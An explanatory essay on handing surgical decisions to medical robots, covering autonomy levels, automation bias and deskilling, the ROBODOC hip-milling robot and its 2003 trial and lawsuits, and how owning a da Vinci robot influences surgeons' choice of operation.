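# Handing clinical decisions to medical robots, and the risk that the clinician follows the machine

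## Which decisions a medical robot can take over

Medical robots are computer-controlled machines that hold, position or move instruments on or inside a patient's body. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared its first surgical robot, AESOP, in 1993 (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024, *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*). AESOP moved the camera in keyhole surgery. The best-known machine today, the da Vinci system, works by teleoperation, which means that a surgeon moves its instruments from a console and the robot makes no movements on its own. Other robots mill bone for artificial joints, cut away prostate tissue with a jet of water or drill the jaw for dental implants. They do some of this work by themselves while a clinician watches and can stop them, which is called supervised autonomy.

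When clinicians hand part of their work to a machine, they often hand over some of the judgement too. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well the machine performs and whether the clinician can still catch its mistakes.

### The decisions in one operation

Gallbladder removal is a common operation, and it contains more separate judgements than a patient might guess. Surgeons usually do it by laparoscopy, working through small cuts with long instruments and a camera. Along the way they decide:

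- whether to operate at all, since many people with gallstones never need surgery;
- by which method: through one large cut, by laparoscopy, or with a robot;
- which structure is which, above all which tube is the cystic duct (it drains the gallbladder, and the surgeon has to cut it) and which is the common bile duct (it carries bile to the gut and has to stay whole);
- where to cut;
- when to stop, or change method, because inflammation or scarring hides the anatomy.

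Confusing the two ducts is the mistake surgeons fear most here. They guard against it with a check called the critical view of safety. Before cutting the cystic duct or its artery, they clear away tissue until they can see that only those two structures run into the gallbladder. If they cannot get that view, they can image the ducts with dye or convert to open surgery.

Software already helps with several of these decisions. *The digital scalpel* (O'Keeffe, 2026), a commentary on artificial intelligence in surgery, describes programs that estimate from signs of inflammation how hard an operation will be, others that mark safe and dangerous zones on the surgeon's screen, and others that check whether the surgeon has reached the critical view. One program of this last kind matched the judgments of blinded expert assessors in every case of a prospective series. Another, running live during operations,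 confirmed the view whenever the surgeons had achieved it and never when inflammation or distorted anatomy had prevented it.

Those results are impressive, but the patients were mostly easy cases. O'Keeffe notes that nearly all the evidence comes from planned operations at single hospitals on gallbladders with little inflammation, while most bile duct injuries occur in operations on inflamed and scarred ones. No regulator has cleared a program to make safety decisions by itself.

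None of this software moves an instrument. Engineers have worked separately on automating surgical cutting, for instance with SRT-H, a research robot that clips and cuts during gallbladder removal. Autonomous surgery remains largely confined to academic research, according to *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), a paper on robotic kidney surgery.

### Four functions

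So a machine can do the looking while the clinician does the cutting, or the reverse. The standard description of this division comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which splits a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different extent.

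In gallbladder removal, a camera arm that follows the instruments automates some of the information gathering, and software that colours in the cystic duct automates analysis. A warning that recommends open surgery automates part of the decision, even though the surgeon can ignore it. A robot that places the clips automates the action.

Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes the human's work as well as replacing some of it. A surgeon using software compares a coloured area with what she can see for herself instead of searching for the duct, and the comparison is probably easier to skip.

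Engineers of medical robots often use a slightly different list, from the technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (2026) applies that list to a proposed robotic assistant. The machine would generate low-level motion goals, monitor the tissue and the tools, and execute limited movements. The surgeon would still select among options for the task as a whole and could override the machine at any time.

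This division may be safe, but a surgeon has less independence than the word "select" suggests when a machine generates her options and she relies on its account of the state of the tissue. If the right option is missing, she has to notice that herself.

### Levels of autonomy

Most writers on surgical robots reduce all this to one number, from 0 for no autonomy to 5 for no human involvement. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, a July 2026 review, traces the six levels to a framework by Yang and colleagues and notes that no system has yet reached level 5. Lee and colleagues adapted the framework for surgery. The table summarizes their definitions and gives an example of each level found among the robots they counted.

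| Level | What the machine does | What the surgeon does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Nothing: there is no robot | Everything | Ordinary laparoscopic instruments |
| 1, robot assistance | Filters tremor, or guides and limits the surgeon's movements | Controls every movement directly and continuously | Da Vinci |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action | Supplies the settings and selects the action | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
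| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes plans for the individual patient, then carries out the approved one | Chooses or revises the plan, and watches | TSolution One, which mills bone for hip and knee implants |
| 4, high-level autonomy | Selects the best plan itself and can finish without help | Approves the plan and supervises | None in the FDA review |
| 5, full autonomy | Plans and performs the whole procedure, whatever goes wrong | May step in, but never has to | None in the FDA review |

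Dental implant surgery shows how level 1 and level 2 robots differ on the same task. As *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* explains, with a level 1 system the dentist holds the drill while the robot steadies it and limits where the drill can go. With a level 2 system, the robot drills the hole or places the implant according to the plan, and the dentist supervises. Some level 2 systems need the dentist to position the arm in the mouth first, while others move it to the site automatically once the dentist has defined the path in and out.

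The grades are less objective than they look in the table. In *Surgery 4.0*, Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) put robotic bone milling at level 4, while Lee and colleagues put it at level 3. Gumbs and colleagues also put laser eye surgery at level 4, and say a cardiac pacemaker works at level 5 "in all but name", since it senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician involved.

The two groups seem to disagree because they focus on different functions. Gumbs and colleagues ask whether the surgeon's hand or the machine alters the tissue, while Lee and colleagues give more weight to where the plan comes from. Gumbs and colleagues write that in laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and the laser then runs a programmed sequence. That fits Lee's definition of level 2 at least as well as level 4.

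### What the level leaves out

Agreeing on a robot's level would still not establish who makes the decisions. Da Vinci is a level 1 robot because the surgeon controls all its movements. But someone chose a robotic operation before surgery began, and the robot's availability may have influenced that choice, because the hospital has paid for the machine, the surgeon has trained on it, and patients may ask for it. Lee's definitions include decisions made before surgery among the machine's tasks only at level 5. The availability of a level 1 robot can therefore influence the choice of operation without changing the robot's level.

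Guidance software is not on the scale for a different reason. Lee and colleagues excluded stand-alone software and navigation systems with no motorised part because neither meets the definition of a robot. A program that identifies the cystic duct for the surgeon therefore has no level, even though it informs the most dangerous decision in the operation.

The level also hides differences between a robot's capabilities, because Lee and colleagues grade each robot by its most autonomous one. Senhance, a system for laparoscopic surgery, is at level 2, as is AquaBeam. Senhance's listed features include automated camera control and software that identifies anatomy, while AquaBeam removes tissue. A patient would probably consider that a large difference, and Lee and colleagues say that the level does not fully measure risk, which depends on the procedure.

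Marano, Barone and colleagues (2026), in *The robotic PIANO*, propose asking more specific questions: who may start an action, who may veto it, how control changes hands, and who can rescue the patient when something fails. The answers can change within one operation, since a way of sharing control that works during calm dissection may fail during a haemorrhage. They also warn against assuming that a single console means a single decision-maker, because anaesthetists, nurses and bedside assistants notice things that the surgeon, absorbed in the console image, may miss. They acknowledge that nobody has tested their framework in practice yet, but the questions seem to be the right ones. A surgeon who has a stop button but cannot tell when to press it is formally in charge without having what ethicists call meaningful human control.

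### How many robots have reached which level

Despite its faults, the scale lets researchers count the robots at each level. Lee and colleagues searched three FDA databases for surgical robots that the agency cleared from 2015 to 2023, including older machines that received new clearances in that period. They started with 37,981 records, read 6,445 documents in full and identified 49 distinct robots. One researcher screened the records alone, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have disagreed.

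Of the 49 robots, 42 (86%) were at level 1, four (8%) at level 2 and three (6%) at level 3. The level 3 machines mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles for transplants. These are shares of models on the market and don't measure how many patients each model treats.

Lee and colleagues see a trend towards greater autonomy, but the evidence for it is weak. The three robots at level 3, the top group, were first cleared in 2011, 2011 and 2015, and no others had joined them in eight years. The only growth was at level 2, with three new robots from 2017 onwards. However, older robots may have gained autonomous features in later versions, which a count by date of first clearance would miss.

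Only 19 of the 49 robots came with clinical testing data: all three at level 3, three of the four at level 2 and 13 of the 42 at level 1. Forty-four of the 49 reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. After a long chain of such comparisons, the newest device can be quite unlike the first, a problem known as predicate creep.

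The FDA's terminology adds to the confusion. According to Lee and colleagues, the agency has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since 2015 to stress that the surgeon keeps direct and continuous control. With seven of the 49 robots, the surgeon does not have this degree of control.

No newer count seems to have replaced this one. An August 2026 review, *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, still takes its figures from Lee and colleagues.

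### How people misjudge a machine

Which functions a machine takes over matters much more because clinicians do not always catch its errors. Researchers have separate names for the ways clinicians miss these errors and for the opposite mistake of rejecting the machine's output when it is correct.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself, even when the suggestion is wrong. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts a much-cited 1992 flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, in which an automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same error.

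Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they see it and follow the machine anyway. Both forms require that contrary evidence was available. If a surgeon cuts at a wrongly placed mark and nothing on the screen could have warned her, she was unlucky or badly equipped, and calling her biased would misplace the blame.

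Automation complacency is weaker monitoring of a machine because it has usually been right. If a program that normally warns of a bile duct in the way gives no warning, a complacent surgeon may miss the duct because she has stopped looking for it. In automation bias, she would instead be following the program's bad advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues tested this difference in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. They compared wrong advice with missing advice at the first failure after a run of correct performance.

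Complacency and automation bias overlap in practice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that how people allocate attention contributes to both. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for the operator's attention, as they do in most operating rooms. Experts and novices alike showed both problems. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. On this evidence, which predates today's surgical software, telling surgeons to stay alert is a weak safeguard.

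Under-reliance is not using a machine's help when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, called this disuse and distinguished it from misuse, their word for relying on automation too much. Later experimenters found that people who see an algorithm make a mistake often stop using it, even when it outperforms human judgement, which is called algorithm aversion.

O'Keeffe thinks the risk is that surgeons will trust AI too much, not too little. But in one of his own examples, a program flags the critical view as unsafe and recommends open surgery, the surgeon disagrees and carries on, and the patient suffers a bile duct injury. If the program was right, the surgeon trusted it too little.

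Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task unaided after routinely doing it with a machine. It builds up over months or years and becomes apparent when the machine is off. O'Keeffe counts this loss as part of complacency, but the two need different remedies. A clinician whose attention has lapsed can pay attention again in the next case, but may still not know what to do if they have lost the skill.

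### Handing over by degrees

Together, these terms suggest how control could pass to machines without anyone deciding that it should. When a machine does a task well, clinicians check it less, so they miss its remaining errors and get less practice. When a manufacturer or hospital later proposes automating the next step, the machine is compared with clinicians who have lost some of their skill, so the proposal looks reasonable and the cycle repeats.

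This is a hypothesis, and any of its links could be wrong. Experiments support the first link fairly well, showing that people monitor reliable machines less closely. Showing that less checking hides errors that matter would require cases in which a clinician could have caught a fault but didn't, and a patient was harmed. Showing deskilling would require measuring how well clinicians work unaided before and after they get used to the machine. The link from lost skill to further automation looks the weakest, because hospitals might automate the next step for other reasons, such as lower cost, a persuasive salesman, or improvements in the machine.

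Gradual handover need not be sinister. Participants at a US workshop expected autonomy to arrive task by task, starting with orthopaedics, needle placement and other procedures with predictable geometry, according to the *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (2026). They expected it to support clinicians, not replace them. Small steps are easier to test than large ones, but a trial of one step compares the machine with clinicians as they are at the time, so it would not show a slow decline in their skill.

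The case for delegation is that if a machine does a task better than a person, the machine should do it, and a clinician who insists on working by hand is harming patients. Surgeons vary in skill, and they get tired. Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025), in *At the cutting edge*, list better precision, fewer errors and improved outcomes as the hopes behind autonomous surgery. Autonomous surgery might also help in emergencies when no expert is available. Gumbs and colleagues add that medicine accepted autonomous devices long ago. The pacemaker is a good example, because no doctor could supervise every heartbeat.

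On this view, some deskilling is harmless. If the laser breaks down before an eye operation, the surgeon can postpone the operation, so it hardly matters that she could not reshape a cornea by hand. But if a robot stops halfway through removing an inflamed gallbladder, the patient cannot wait. The takeover, when the clinician stops the machine and continues by hand, then depends on someone having kept up the skill.

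Applying the principle also requires evidence that the machine is better in hard cases as well as easy ones. Researchers have tested gallbladder software least in the hard cases, where a surgeon is most likely to have to overrule it.

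## ROBODOC: a robot that cut bone from a fixed plan

In a hip replacement, the surgeon removes the worn ball at the top of the thigh bone and pushes a metal stem into the hollow of the bone. The stem carries a new ball, which turns in an artificial socket. Surgeons cement some stems in place. Others hold only if bone grows onto the metal, so the hollow has to match the stem closely. Surgeons traditionally shape the hollow with hand rasps. ROBODOC, a robot from the Californian company Integrated Surgical Systems, shaped it with a computer-controlled cutter.

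A medical centre in Sacramento hosted a robotic hip replacement in 1992, according to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), a post by the liability insurer Medmarc. The post doesn't name the robot, but it was almost certainly ROBODOC. The company behind it was based in Sacramento, and one of its developers, the surgeon William Bargar, ran a pilot study on ten patients that year, according to Caetano da Rosa's history of the machine, *Robodoc* (2007).

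### From scan to cut

Before the operation, the surgeon placed metal pins in the patient's thigh bone. A CT scan then recorded the bone and the pins in three dimensions. On a planning computer called ORTHODOC, the surgeon picked a stem from a catalogue and positioned it inside the image of the bone. *Frühergebnisse nach computerunterstütztem Robotereinsatz in der zementfreien Hüftgelenkstotalendoprothetik*, a dissertation from Giessen, puts the precision of this planning at 0.1 millimetres along the bone. ORTHODOC calculated the cavity the stem needed, and the surgeon sent the plan to the robot.

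In the operating room, the surgeon opened the hip by hand, took the joint apart and cut off the head of the thigh bone. The team clamped the leg in a rigid holder. The robot then located the pins and used them to line up the scan and the plan with the bone on the table, a step called registration. It milled the cavity by itself in about 20 minutes, with a cutter that turned 70,000 times a minute under a jet of cooling water. The surgeon watched on a monitor and could interrupt the milling, and a force sensor was meant to prevent errors. Afterwards the surgeon inserted the stem and fitted the socket by hand.

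The surgeon therefore still decided whether to operate, which stem to use and where it should sit, but had to do so before the cutter started. Caetano da Rosa writes that the robot could not change the plan during the operation or sense resistance. A surgeon using a rasp notices when the bone is harder or softer than expected, and can change direction or try another size. With ROBODOC, she could either let the cutter run or stop it and finish by hand.

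Martin Börner, the Frankfurt surgeon who became the robot's main user, saw this as an advantage because the robot required better planning and closer study of the patient beforehand. That is plausible, but better planning helps only if the plan covers everything that matters. ORTHODOC calculated the cavity from data on the bone and the pins, and did not account for the surrounding muscles, tendons and nerves.

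### How it spread in Germany

The argument for ROBODOC was that bone would grow faster and better onto a closely fitting stem, and that an exactly positioned implant would carry loads better. Both assumptions were reasonable, but neither had much evidence behind it. Doctors hoped that implants would last longer as a result. Sundhedsstyrelsen, the Danish health authority, noted in an alert on ROBODOC and similar robots that people commonly assumed a link between surgical precision and durability, but that nobody had documented it scientifically. It added that these operations usually succeed anyway, which left a robot little room to improve on them.

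When the first German hospital bought the robot in 1994, the evidence consisted of a feasibility study on 26 dogs, Bargar's ten patients and a randomised trial with about 140 patients at three US hospitals. *Active Robotics for Total Hip Arthroplasty*, a review of such machines, reports that in the trial the robot group's stems fitted better and were positioned more accurately on X-ray. Three patients in the manual group had a fractured thigh bone, compared with none in the robot group. But the robotic operations took longer, and the patients lost more blood and functioned no better afterwards.

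The FDA did not approve ROBODOC for sale, because American law required more extensive human studies than the company had provided. German law did not require clinical trials for such a device. The testing body TÜV Rheinland certified it in 1994, and the BGU, an accident hospital in Frankfurt, became the first in Europe to use it. *Robot-assisted surgery in total hip replacement* (Börner, Bauer and Lahmer, 1997) reported that the hospital had treated 250 patients and had acquired a second robot because follow-up had gone well.

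The review of active robots cites 870 German patients whose average score for pain and function rose from 43.7 before surgery to 91.5 after it. But patients usually improve a great deal after a hip replacement, so the rise can't show that the robot contributed to it.

The publicity was much less cautious. The Frankfurt hospital said on its website that there were no complications specific to the robot and promised that patients could take their first steps the day after surgery, which was also possible after an ordinary operation. The site carried pictures of successful athletes, according to a later article on the same events, *Operationsroboter* (Caetano da Rosa, 2008). Regional broadcasters presented the robot as an outstanding American innovation. Caetano da Rosa thinks this coverage may have pressured other hospitals to buy one as proof of their excellence.

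Maquet, a German maker of operating tables, soon built a competitor called CASPAR, which worked on the same principle but had one more joint. A surgeon in Erlangen first used it on a patient in December 1997. Maquet advertised contact between bone and implant over 90% of the surface. It also marketed the robot directly to hospital administrators, and 33 German hospitals eventually had one.

About 10,000 patients in Germany had a ROBODOC hip operation between 1994 and 2004, 4,931 of them at the Frankfurt hospital. The number of robots is less certain, because Caetano da Rosa writes in her first article that 60 hospitals bought a ROBODOC, but in her second that 60 is the total for ROBODOC and CASPAR machines. Most hospitals that bought a ROBODOC used it fewer than 100 times, so many surgical teams can't have had much practice with it.

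Some specialists objected early. At a meeting of ROBODOC users in Vienna in 1997, Michael Nogler spoke about the problems of cutting through the greater trochanter, the knob at the top of the thigh bone where hip muscles attach. A German working group on joint replacement publicly warned against robotic operations in 1999, but few patients would have heard either warning.

### The 2003 trial

Surgeons had been using the robot routinely for nine years by the time a larger randomised comparison appeared. Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned 154 patients, 80 to manual surgery and 74 to ROBODOC, used the same model of stem in both groups, and followed the patients for two years.

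In 13 of the 74 robotic operations (18%), the system failed and the surgeons finished by hand. The table's figures for dislocations and revisions in the robot group exclude those 13 patients. A dislocation occurs when the new ball slips out of its socket, and a revision is a repeat operation on the implant.

| Outcome | ROBODOC | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Average operating time | 107 minutes | 82 minutes |
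| Average difference in leg length | 0.18 cm | 0.96 cm |
| Average tilt of the stem from the line of the bone | 0.34° | 0.84° |
| Dislocations | 11 of 61 (18%) | 3 of 80 (4%) |
| Revisions for repeated dislocation or severe limping | 8 of 61 (13%) | 0 of 78 |

The manual group's last figure excludes two patients whose revisions were due to infection. Counts of all revisions differ slightly between sources. *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty*, a later systematic review, reports nine revisions in the robot group and two in the manual group.

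Leaving out the 13 converted patients is a weakness, because randomised trials should normally analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. But even if none of those 13 had a dislocation, including them would still leave the robotic group with a high dislocation rate of 11 in 74, or 15%.

ROBODOC did clearly better on the measures its developers had aimed to improve. Patients' legs were more equal in length, and the stems were straighter. The robot group also scored better on one scale of hip function at six months and on two at twelve, but the groups' scores no longer differed by 24 months. Honl and colleagues concluded that the technology needed further development before its widespread use would be justified.

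### How accurate milling can go with a worse operation

The probable explanation is that ROBODOC's cutter needed a larger opening to reach the bone than a surgeon with a rasp. It milled along a straight path from the top of the thigh bone, right beside the attachment of the gluteus medius, the muscle that keeps the pelvis level when a person stands on one leg. If that muscle's tendon tears, the patient limps, and the hip loses some of the muscle tension that holds the ball in the socket.

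Honl and colleagues found a ruptured gluteus medius tendon in every revision operation in the trial. They believed muscle damage caused the extra dislocations, although the trial did not test this directly. Ludwig Zichner, an orthopaedic surgeon who reoperated on several ROBODOC patients, told Caetano da Rosa that the milling and rasping had destroyed a lot of soft tissue. *Comparison of Surgical Time, Short-term Adverse Events, and Implant Placement Accuracy*, an analysis of randomised trials of hip replacement, cites some supporting evidence from another study, in which 61% of robot patients showed the sign of weak hip muscles after surgery, against 26% of manual patients.

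The stop button offered little protection against this kind of harm. When the system broke down, surgeons noticed and took over, as they did 13 times in the trial. But when the cutter followed its plan perfectly and the patient lost a tendon because of the opening around it, the monitor showed a successful operation, and the limp or dislocation came later. The surgeon had made that opening by hand, so on paper nobody had delegated the decision. In practice, the robot needed a clear, straight path, and that largely determined the opening she made.

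There may have been no visible sign of a problem during the milling, so this was not automation bias. The problem would have been easier to catch between operations, when someone could have compared limps and dislocations in ROBODOC patients with those in patients whose surgeons cut the bone by hand.

### What can be said for the robot

The muscle damage might have come from surgical technique, in which case a better approach to the bone or a more practised team could have kept the accuracy without the harm. *No functional impairment after Robodoc total hip arthroplasty*, a gait study from 2002, gives this some support. It raised the possibility that the rigid leg holder harmed the hip muscles, and compared 25 patients who had robotic surgery with 25 who had conventional surgery, six months after their operations. Neither group walked normally, but the reduction in hip movement did not differ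 significantly between them. With only 25 patients in each group, though, the study could easily have missed damage that affects one patient in eight.

The robot also had advantages. Rasping can crack the thigh bone, and it can force fat and marrow into the bloodstream, where they may block vessels in the lungs. *Evidence for robots*, a 2017 review, describes a trial of 71 patients in which severe events of this kind were rarer with ROBODOC. The developers also made a version without pins, which surgeons could use after 1998. It spared patients the extra procedure and the knee pain it caused in some of them.

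Results with later hip robots look better. *Robot-assisted total hip arthroplasty*, a review from October 2026, cites a comparison of more than 16,000 matched patients in which 0.09% of robot patients returned to hospital with a dislocation, against 0.39% of manual patients. That study was not randomised, and hospitals with robots may differ from others in ways the matching did not account for. The *Asia-Pacific expert consensus on robotic-assisted hip and knee arthroplasty*, also from 2026, concluded that robots do not significantly reduce dislocations, and 93% of delegates agreed. Many of the newer robots guide a tool that the surgeon holds, so good results with them are weak evidence for automatic milling of the thigh bone.

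No one has confirmed that ROBODOC's closer fit made implants last longer, which was the original reason for using it. Caetano da Rosa estimates that a fair test would have needed about 15 years of follow-up, longer than any manufacturer could afford to wait before selling. The economic point is fair, but two years of follow-up were enough to reveal the dislocations.

### The shutdown and the lawsuits

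In January 2003, the magazine *Der Spiegel* published the first prominent critical article, in which several specialists and injured patients spoke against the method. A patient who had chosen ROBODOC after seeing a television programme could barely walk after the operation, and that month she founded a group for others like her.

The MDS, an advisory body to Germany's health insurers, then reviewed 60 publications on the robot. In April 2004 it reported that it had found no proof that ROBODOC was better than manual surgery, and a tendency towards more complications. In a heading in its activity report for 2003 and 2004 (*Tätigkeitsbericht*), the MDS described the method as still at the stage of clinical testing. By then, surgeons had used it on thousands of people outside any trial. The federal device regulator published a critical statement in May 2004, and German hospitals stopped using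 the robots. Börner later said the robots might still have been running if patients had not protested.

German patients also sued the manufacturer in California in December 2004. According to a company filing quoted in KevinMD's medical blog post *Nobody's safe* (2005), they called the robot "defective and dangerous". They argued that the company had used Germans as test subjects for a machine it could not sell at home. The court dismissed the case, reasoning that German courts should hear it because German doctors had treated German patients in German hospitals. In 2008, Caetano da Rosa counted nearly 200 ongoing proceedings in Germany and some settlements for five-figure sums. It is unclear how most of the proceedings ended.

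One case reached Germany's highest civil court. The patient had received her implant in September 1995, in an operation that lasted five and a half hours. The stem was exactly where it should be, but afterwards she had a damaged nerve and impaired movement in her leg and foot. Surgeons fitted the new socket by hand, and an expert testified that they cannot always avoid overstretching this nerve during that step. The evidence therefore did not prove that the robot had caused the injury.

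In *VI ZR 323/04* (2006), the Bundesgerichtshof accepted that the hospital had been entitled to use ROBODOC. Doctors may offer a new method if a responsible comparison with standard treatment justifies it, taking into account the expected benefits and the known and suspected drawbacks of each. But they must explain the alternative and tell the patient unmistakably that the new method may carry unknown risks. They don't have to give this warning for standard treatment, because the court thought it would only confuse and worry people. The hospital had told the patient that the method was new but had not explicitly warned her about unknown risks.

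She lost anyway. Doctors had warned her about nerve damage, although they were describing the conventional operation, and the court held that she had accepted that risk when she consented. It also held that doctors need not tell patients about conjecture over a new method unless the suspicions are solid enough that patients should be able to weigh them. Critics had voiced suspicions in 1995, but the study that showed more nerve damage with ROBODOC dated from 2003.

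The rule seems right, but a patient who hears that unknown risks are possible still can't tell whether they are large or small, and neither can her surgeon. Buchner (2006) asks in the subtitle of *Der Einsatz neuer medizinischer Behandlungsmethoden*, a commentary on the judgment, whether the answer is informing patients or preventive control. For ROBODOC, a randomised trial before the robot spread would probably have protected patients better than any consent form. Certification does not remove the duty to warn. *Haftung bei Neulandmethode* (2022), an article on a later ruling about a spinal implant, explains that a treatment can still count as new in law when the device carries the European CE mark.

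### Why fixed plans work for lasers and radiation

ROBODOC's troubles are not evidence against all machines that carry out fixed plans. In laser eye surgery, the lasers also follow a fixed plan as they cut a flap in the cornea and reshape the tissue beneath it. In radiosurgery, a machine delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain while the clinician supervises. Gumbs and colleagues group both with bone milling, but the conditions differ in ways that probably matter. This is an inference from how the treatments work, as no trial has compared them.

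The most obvious difference is access. A laser can reach the cornea without anyone moving muscle aside, and radiation passes through the skull without an incision, but a milling cutter needs an open path through the patient. All three treatments also require the target to stay in its planned position, but holding an eye or a head still is easier on the body than clamping a leg with its hip joint taken apart.

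The plans also differ in how much of the outcome they account for. A laser changes the shape of the cornea, which largely determines how well the eye focuses. ROBODOC improved the fit of the implant's stem in the hope that this would make the implant last. In radiosurgery, the planning team calculates the dose to healthy tissue as well as to the target, so it can weigh the harm to that tissue before anyone approves the plan. ORTHODOC gave the surgeon no comparable estimate of how much the cutter's path would damage the muscles.

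Lasers and radiation machines will still carry out a wrong plan. If someone enters the wrong correction for an eye, the laser cuts it as entered, and a supervisor who sees the machine running smoothly has no reason to stop it. Catching the error depends on checking the measurements and the plan before the machine starts.

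## Da Vinci: when owning a robot shapes the choice of operation

The Californian company Intuitive Surgical makes the da Vinci robot. Unlike ROBODOC, it cuts nothing by itself; a surgeon at a console controls every movement. Spillman and Sade (2014), in *I, Robotic Surgeon*, wrote that the autonomy in robotic surgery lies with the surgeon. That is correct as a description of who moves the instruments.

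By the time the surgeon sits down to operate, someone has already decided to use the robot. Open surgery or ordinary laparoscopy, which is keyhole surgery without a robot, would often have been possible too. No software recommends the robot over these methods, so a surgeon who chooses it too readily is not showing automation bias. The pressure on her comes from her hospital, her patients and her own training.

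### How fast the robot spread

*Trends in the Adoption of Robotic Surgery for Common Surgical Procedures* (Sheetz, Claflin and Dimick, 2020) tracked the robot's spread using a registry of 169,404 patients at 73 Michigan hospitals. Trained nurses recorded the method of each operation from the surgeon's report, which is more reliable than billing codes. Between January 2012 and June 2018, the robotic share of general surgery rose from 1.8% to 15.1%. For groin hernia repair it rose from 0.7% to 28.8%, but for gallbladder removal only from 2.5% to 7.5%. The share of surgeons who used the robot rose from 8.7% to 35.1%.

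Robotic surgery grew across the US, not only in Michigan. *Trends in Use of Robotic Surgery for Privately Insured Patients* reports that among patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, the robotic share of four operations rose from 0.5% in 2010 to 11.9% in 2018. Growth has continued since, at least in weight-loss surgery. In the registry data used in *Procedure-specific outcomes of robotic versus laparoscopic Roux-en-Y gastric bypass and biliopancreatic diversion*, the robotic share of gastric bypasses rose from 8.6% in 2015 to 44.0% in 2024.

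Twenty-three of the Michigan hospitals started robotic general surgery during the study, which let Sheetz and colleagues compare surgeons' choices before and after. Surgeons there used the robot for 3.1% of operations in the first year and 13.1% in the fourth. Before the robot arrived, laparoscopy's share of operations had been rising by 1.3 percentage points a year. Afterwards it fell by 0.3 points a year, and the decline of open surgery slowed. So surgeons seem to have used the robot for many patients who would otherwise have had laparoscopy, which is cheaper and which they already considered safe.

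That was not true of every operation. For groin hernia repair, the average share of open surgery fell from 74% to 60%, while laparoscopy's share rose. Some of those patients probably had keyhole surgery because of the robot. Sheetz and colleagues did not estimate what would have happened at these hospitals without a robot, so part of the change may have had other causes.

### Dr M's job offer

A fictional case in the *AMA Journal of Ethics* shows how a hospital can influence a surgeon without telling her which operation to do. *Should Organizational Investment in Robotic Surgical Technology Ever Influence Surgeons' Decisions* (Rosen and Edelman, 2023) comments on the case of Dr M, who is applying for a job at a university hospital known for its robots. Interviewers ask how many robotic operations she has done, and the marketing director wants to feature her on the hospital's website and in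 advertisements. The hospital offers her two full days of operating time with access to the robot. Dr M likes robotic surgery and wants the job, but she worries that being hired as a robotic surgeon will gradually narrow her choices, even for patients who would do better with open surgery or laparoscopy.

The most obvious source of pressure is the robot's price, which can reach $2.5 million, plus $150,000 to $200,000 a year for service and maintenance. Dr M may feel that she has to help earn this back. Rosen and Edelman think this reasoning is mistaken, because the hospital owes the money whether or not she uses the robot. Each robotic operation also adds costs, since instruments need replacing after a set number of uses and operations can take longer. Medicare and many private insurers pay nothing extra for the robot. If laparoscopy would work equally well, using the robot to "recover" its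 price can increase the hospital's loss.

This argument works best if the patient would have come to the hospital anyway. A robot that attracts patients from a rival hospital brings in income, and administrators may be buying it for that reason. Sheetz and colleagues cite research in which patients were two to five times as likely to have robotic surgery in very competitive healthcare markets as in uncompetitive ones. They suspect that the robot spread mainly because of economic pressure on hospitals and a feeling that one must have the latest technology.

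Dr M's two reserved days create a different incentive. If she has too few patients who need the robot, she can fill the gaps with patients for whom laparoscopy would be enough, and her reserved days will look well used. Rosen and Edelman advise against this because many hospital systems own only one or two robots. At the University of California, San Diego, the number of surgeons using robots rose from 12 to 28 between 2006 and 2016, and yearly robotic operations rose from 120 to 586. Every unnecessary robotic case can take a slot from a patient who would benefit more.

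Sheetz and colleagues cite evidence that hospitals start advertising robotic surgery as soon as they acquire a robot. If Dr M's hospital advertises her robotic surgery, some patients will choose her because of the robot, and she will have to disappoint them whenever she recommends something else.

Patients' preferences also depend on how someone describes the options. Rosen and Edelman cite an experiment in which people were more likely to choose robotic surgery when it was described as "innovative" or "state-of-the-art" than when they were told about uncertainty in the evidence. A surgeon who describes it in such terms can therefore create demand for robotic surgery and then feel obliged to meet it.

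Doctors can favour robotic surgery even in US Veterans Affairs hospitals, where surgeons have no financial incentive to prefer one procedure. Researchers there analysed what doctors said about prostate cancer surgery during 252 appointments at four centres, according to DOTmed's *Are doctors biased about the pros and cons of robotic surgery?*. The doctors were more likely to describe robotic surgery as superior if their centre had a robot. The researchers also saw them adjusting their descriptions to manage patients' emotions and demands for the technology.

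This is probably the most direct evidence that owning a robot changes the advice patients get, though it comes from only four centres, which may have differed in other ways. Some of the change has an innocent explanation, since surgeons who use a robot every week may get better results with it than with the alternative. But a patient who hears that robotic surgery is superior will take that as a statement about the method, when it may be true only of that surgeon.

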